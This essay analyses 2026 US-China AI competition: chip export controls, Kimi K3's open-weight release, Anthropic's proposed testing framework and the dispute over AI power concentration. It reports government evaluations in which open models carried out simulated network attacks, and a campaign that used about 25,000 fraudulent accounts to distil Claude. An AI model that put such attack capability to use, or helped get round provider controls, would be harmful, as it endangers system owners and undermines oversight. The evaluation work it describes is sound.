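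A couple of months after R1's release, Amodei partly conceded the point about Chinese chips in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He allowed that the controls might be "stimulating China", but he put Huawei about four years behind Nvidia and expected the gap to take ten or twenty years to close, by which time he thought the contest would be over.

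### The forecasts in late 2026

Amodei was right about Huawei. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026 and that its flagship chip does about a seventh as much work. Huawei's total output would therefore have roughly 1/25 of the computing power of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

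In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They worked out its power from the cooling equipment on the roofs, then estimated which chips Huawei could have installed. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

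However, Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this foreign capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times that of the Inner Mongolian site. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that renting worried him less than exports because the US could cut off access at any moment, though he wanted the renting stopped eventually. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have limited some of it, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. Chan's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the US restricted remote access through third countries, which some policymakers had called a loophole. By then almost half of Amodei's critical period of 2026 and 2027 had passed,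 and Chinese companies keep whatever models they trained in the meantime.

In December 2026 DeepSeek announced that Huawei's chips were handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, and it published the code, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the system typically began answering in 277 milliseconds. Reusing earlier calculations helped a great deal, since the system had already processed 97.2% of the input, according to Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026). These results do not refute Amodei, because they concern running a finished model, which is easier than training one. But an analyst whom the newspaper interviewed pointed out that every job moved to Huawei's chips could free a better chip for training.

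America has kept its lead in chips, but its lead in models is much smaller than Amodei wanted. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published in November 2026, Dan Wang puts American developers six to nine months ahead, with about seven times China's computing power. Clark put the lead at six to eight months in April 2025. Amodei's plan was to have a two-year lead and spend six months of it on safety, which would use up most or all of a lead of six to nine months. The gap may grow now that the US has restricted rented chips and American companies are fighting distillation. Tao cites a CNBC report that it could widen through 2027.

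Amodei's prediction that only a few companies would soon be able to build good reasoning models was less accurate. Nearly two years later, DeepSeek is still building them, Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused new alarm in July 2026, and Alibaba launched a new flagship in November. The best models still come from a handful of American companies, so a narrower version of the prediction holds. But Amodei expected rising costs to push the others out, and he didn't address the cheaper route Clark had described, in which followers learn from the leaders' outputs.

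Clark's forecast has held up well. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track. It also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. Export controls do little to limit the use of Chinese models in America. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the chips and cloud services behind America's advantage also give Chinese models a platform on which to spread.

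## Kimi K3 in July 2026: Amodei's case for testing instead of a ban

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to let anyone download them by 27 July. K3 ranked second on one index of AI models and third on another, according to Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter. Lambert guessed that a gap previously estimated at six to nine months had shrunk to three to five months.

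Some officials in Washington had wanted to restrict Chinese open models for a while. According to a 20 July Axios report, summarised by the marketing news site PPC Land, the Trump administration's Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The White House had discussed letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared for innovation blocked these plans, but Kimi's rise and the departure of advisers such as Sriram Krishnan had since shifted the balance toward restrictions. One unnamed source said that leading AI companies or their allies asked the administration every three to five months to ban open models.

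Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Its 25 initial signatories included Microsoft and Meta. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had grouped OpenAI with Anthropic two days before the letter appeared. Axios reported that this left Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign. On 27 July, Moonshot released K3's weights, a 1.56-terabyte download according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), and Amodei published his reply to the letter.

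### Clark on a shrinking gap

Before K3's weights were released, Clark discussed the model in *Import AI 465* alongside new measurements from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the hacking skills of open models with those of closed models released earlier. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. It also let the models attack simulated company networks, which required them to complete a long series of steps by themselves. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack on one of these networks.

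| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline figure was a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, better than it fits DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did worse on a simulated network. A long attack on that network also cost less with the open models. It cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

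"Most notions of AI policy and AI safety rest on control," Clark wrote. He meant that a few companies run the strongest models, so a government can get those companies to install classifiers or check who their customers are. He thought K3 would "completely change this" if Moonshot went through with the release. He expected a boom in new businesses as well as "unknown unknowns", and he did not call for restrictions on open models. He sounded more worried than he had about R1, but his view of proliferation had changed little.

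Early tests suggest that K3 did not change things quite as much as Clark thought, at least for hacking. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 with AISI before the weights came out. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. On the 20-hour network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so it was comparing raw ability.

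K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so this shows only that K3 can break into small, weakly protected systems once it has initial access. Still, anyone could download the model four days after CAISI published the results.

### What Amodei proposed

In the post on Anthropic's website, Amodei's main concern is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or carry out extreme repression. His secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they don't act as their developers intend.

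Amodei argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese open models would not address either fear. A government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, so restricting what American companies download would make little difference. People planning a biological attack are also unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Amodei accepted that open models may carry a higher risk of misuse, but he thought a ban on business use would mostly protect American AI companies from competition.

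This is a good argument against the ban as a defence against those two dangers. But Amodei's post does not discuss the concern behind the White House's liability idea, which was that running a Chinese model might make an American company easier to breach.

Amodei proposed three measures instead of a ban. The US should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, for the reasons he gave after R1, and it should act against industrial-scale distillation. Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to test them for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei called the idea of such testing "close to a consensus". Clark said much the same about a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind. Under that proposal, companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Clark described Anthropic's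 own proposals as "somewhat toothier".

### The complaint against Alibaba

According to Gupta, Anthropic had raised concerns about distillation in a letter to senior members of the Senate Banking Committee on 10 June. The company told them that operators connected to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called it the largest known campaign of its kind and said the aim was to bring Alibaba's Qwen models closer to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models.

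These numbers help explain why such campaigns are hard for a developer to stop. If every account was active throughout, each averaged about 26 requests a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. According to PPC Land, Amodei wrote in a footnote to his post that Anthropic can often identify the accounts only after a lot of distillation has happened.

Critics told Axios that distillation is a normal part of AI development, and that Anthropic is poorly placed to object to it after settling a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion. The settlement may make Anthropic look hypocritical, but it doesn't affect whether Alibaba used fake accounts. The two sides are fairly close on the principle, since the signatories of the Nvidia letter wanted targeted legal measures against unlawful extraction from closed models and Amodei endorsed this.

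Amodei and Lambert disagree about how much distillation matters. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. Lambert, in Interconnects, thought K3 was too good for distillation to explain more than a small part of its quality. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that distillation explains more than that, because K3 is much weaker at hacking and mathematics than its general scores would imply. But Clark, who also noticed some brittleness, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 for popular benchmarks, which could produce the same pattern. If Lambert is right, a crackdown on distillation would gain America little time.

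### When would testing keep weights closed?

Amodei's post does not say what should happen to an open model that fails its tests. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, modelled the power to block unsafe releases on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft. He also wanted developers of advanced models to protect their weights with strong security. An obligation to protect weights from theft does not literally forbid publishing them, but it makes little sense once they are public.

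Anthropic (2026) released a legislative proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, with the essay. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test their models for hacking, loss of control, help with biological weapons, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. An independent evaluator would review their assessments.

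The framework has no provision on open-weight models. Its most relevant clause would let a government agency act if the risk assessment or outside evaluation found that a company's models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe, "even taking active safeguards into account". Suppose two companies train equally capable models, and either model could help a novice make a pathogen once someone removes its refusals. One company keeps its model closed, runs classifiers and bans suspicious users, and the evaluator decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. The other company wants to publish its model's weights. Its model fails the evaluation because almost none of its safeguards would still work after people downloaded it.

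This can fairly be called a neutral safety test, because both companies face the same standard and an open model without dangerous abilities would pass it. Amodei said that testing should settle whether open models are riskier, and he pointed to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" that might make them safer. He didn't describe the method, but the name suggests training a model so that its developer can separate some abilities from the rest. That would help if the developer could leave the dangerous ones out of the published version.

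Amodei's testing proposal can also be called a ban in effect on the strongest open models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* finds his position ambiguous, because he praised open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario?* goes further, claiming that Amodei would send open-source models to "software jail". This exaggerates, since weaker models would be exempt. But if every frontier model soon has some dangerous ability, and nobody finds safeguards that survive fine-tuning, every open model near the frontier will fail the tests. Amodei's own account of why open models are hard to protect makes this the likely result, and he could have said so plainly.

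The framework's enforcement powers also suit open models poorly. The agency could fine a developer, stop it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases order it to restrict access to models already in use. These remedies mostly apply after deployment, which is too late for published weights. The testing before release that Amodei demanded in July suits open models better, but a law would have to let the agency block a developer's first release as well as later ones.

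### The problem of foreign developers

The framework Anthropic proposed in June would not clearly have applied to K3. An American agency has little power over a company in Beijing, and the framework places no duties on the websites that host weights or the cloud companies that run them. Moonshot might also have been too small to meet either of the framework's financial thresholds. Lambert notes in Interconnects that Chinese developers have raised far less money than their American rivals. A company that spends little could therefore come close to the frontier while staying below both thresholds. Amodei's July post called for tests of "all sufficiently capable models", which is broader than the June proposal.

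An American law would therefore mainly bind American publishers. Patience (2026) reported in *Edition 15* that Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, which Meta calls the most capable American open-weight model so far. Meta is certainly big enough to fall under the framework. If evaluators had found the model dangerous and the agency had blocked it, attackers could still have downloaded any comparable Chinese model. Amodei objects that a ban on business use would not stop the people who worry him, and the same objection applies here. Blocking the American model would help only if it was more dangerous than any model already available.

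Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that "even the CCP would need to be on board." He thought a limited agreement was possible because China doesn't want AI-made biological weapons either. But in July, the week K3 was announced, Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI, which is a discouraging sign. Lambert thinks Beijing does watch the risks and had concluded that current models posed no meaningful danger. If so, China might agree to test models for biological weapons risks once it sees evidence of a threat, but it is less likely to hold back models because American evaluators warn about hacking.

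### Does wide access help defenders?

The signatories of Nvidia's letter admitted that developers can't control model weights after releasing them. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks. They also argued that outside researchers can find flaws in open models and build safeguards for them, much as programmers do with open-source software.

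Amodei doubted that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". In biology, he said, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, he said, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid vaccines.

The letter's argument is about cybersecurity, where it is much stronger. A company that finds a flaw in its own software can fix it before anyone exploits it and send the fix to every customer. Lambert adds that restricting Chinese models could leave American defenders with closed models that refuse many security tasks, while attackers abroad use open models that don't. Developers of closed models can avoid this by giving vetted defenders fuller access, and Anthropic asks the government to help companies do so.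 But defenders would then depend on that access continuing, and the June export order took Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks.

Human vulnerability to biological weapons can't be patched like a software flaw. The letter doesn't mention biological weapons, so it doesn't address Amodei's example. But his example doesn't show that current open models can do what he fears, and he presented that as a question to settle by testing.

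Astral Codex Ten takes the danger seriously but argues for waiting. Most terrorists who try biological weapons kill nobody, and AI should make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. So a small attack would come first, and a frightened government would then ban dangerous models. The blog admits that attacks may be too rare, and AI progress too fast, for this warning to come in time. Also, by the time of the first attack, many people would already have the model that made it possible, and perhaps stronger ones. Waiting makes more sense for hacking, where early damage would probably be expensive but recoverable.

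### The argument with Baker about power

In August the dispute turned from safety to who would control AI. The investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei suggest that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called the claim "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and President Trump's former AI czar, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it spreads fear to get rules only it can easily follow.

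According to TechFeed's summary, Baker then argued more generally that if AI is dangerous, society can either concentrate it in the hands of a few companies and politicians or spread it as widely as possible, and that history gives little reason to trust a small group with it.

Amodei called this "a false choice". He compared good regulation to the courts, which can feel elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice. He said Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and that it supports stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. He also cited *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter on slowing frontier development. Anthropic's preferred version of that idea would hold back the very best models while letting everyone else, including open developers, catch up.

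He then argued that AI concentrates power regardless of the law, because the strongest models need so much computing power. He wrote that open weights help a little but "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips". By this he meant roughly the frontier developers and perhaps the companies that make the hardware.

Sacks answered that a regulator would create long queues for approval and handicap America against China. He wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to spread widely, whereas Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". Konwinski (2026) had made a related argument in July in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepted that misuse is a critical problem but thought the safety debate paid too little attention to who gets to build and benefit from AI.

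A download can weaken Anthropic's position even though, as Amodei rightly says, it does not put a small company on equal terms with Anthropic. Lambert argues in Interconnects that strong open models cut the profits of closed developers, which leaves them less money for the next model and makes investors less keen to fund it. He welcomes this because it would give society more time and let more people influence how AI develops. If he is right, open weights limit the power of frontier companies in a way that Amodei does not address in his reply.

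The charge of self-interest is harder to settle. Anthropic's thresholds exempt startups, so its rules would not crush every competitor, contrary to what Sacks implies. But the rules would place the greatest burden on large companies that give away models nearly as good as Claude, and those companies threaten Anthropic's prices most. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it sells chips to people who run open models.

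Kahn sides with Amodei on regulation and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict food safety rules. The comparison works for ordinary compliance costs but less well for open weights. A restaurant that fails an inspection can clean its kitchen and reopen, while a developer with a dangerous model may have no known way to make it safe to publish.
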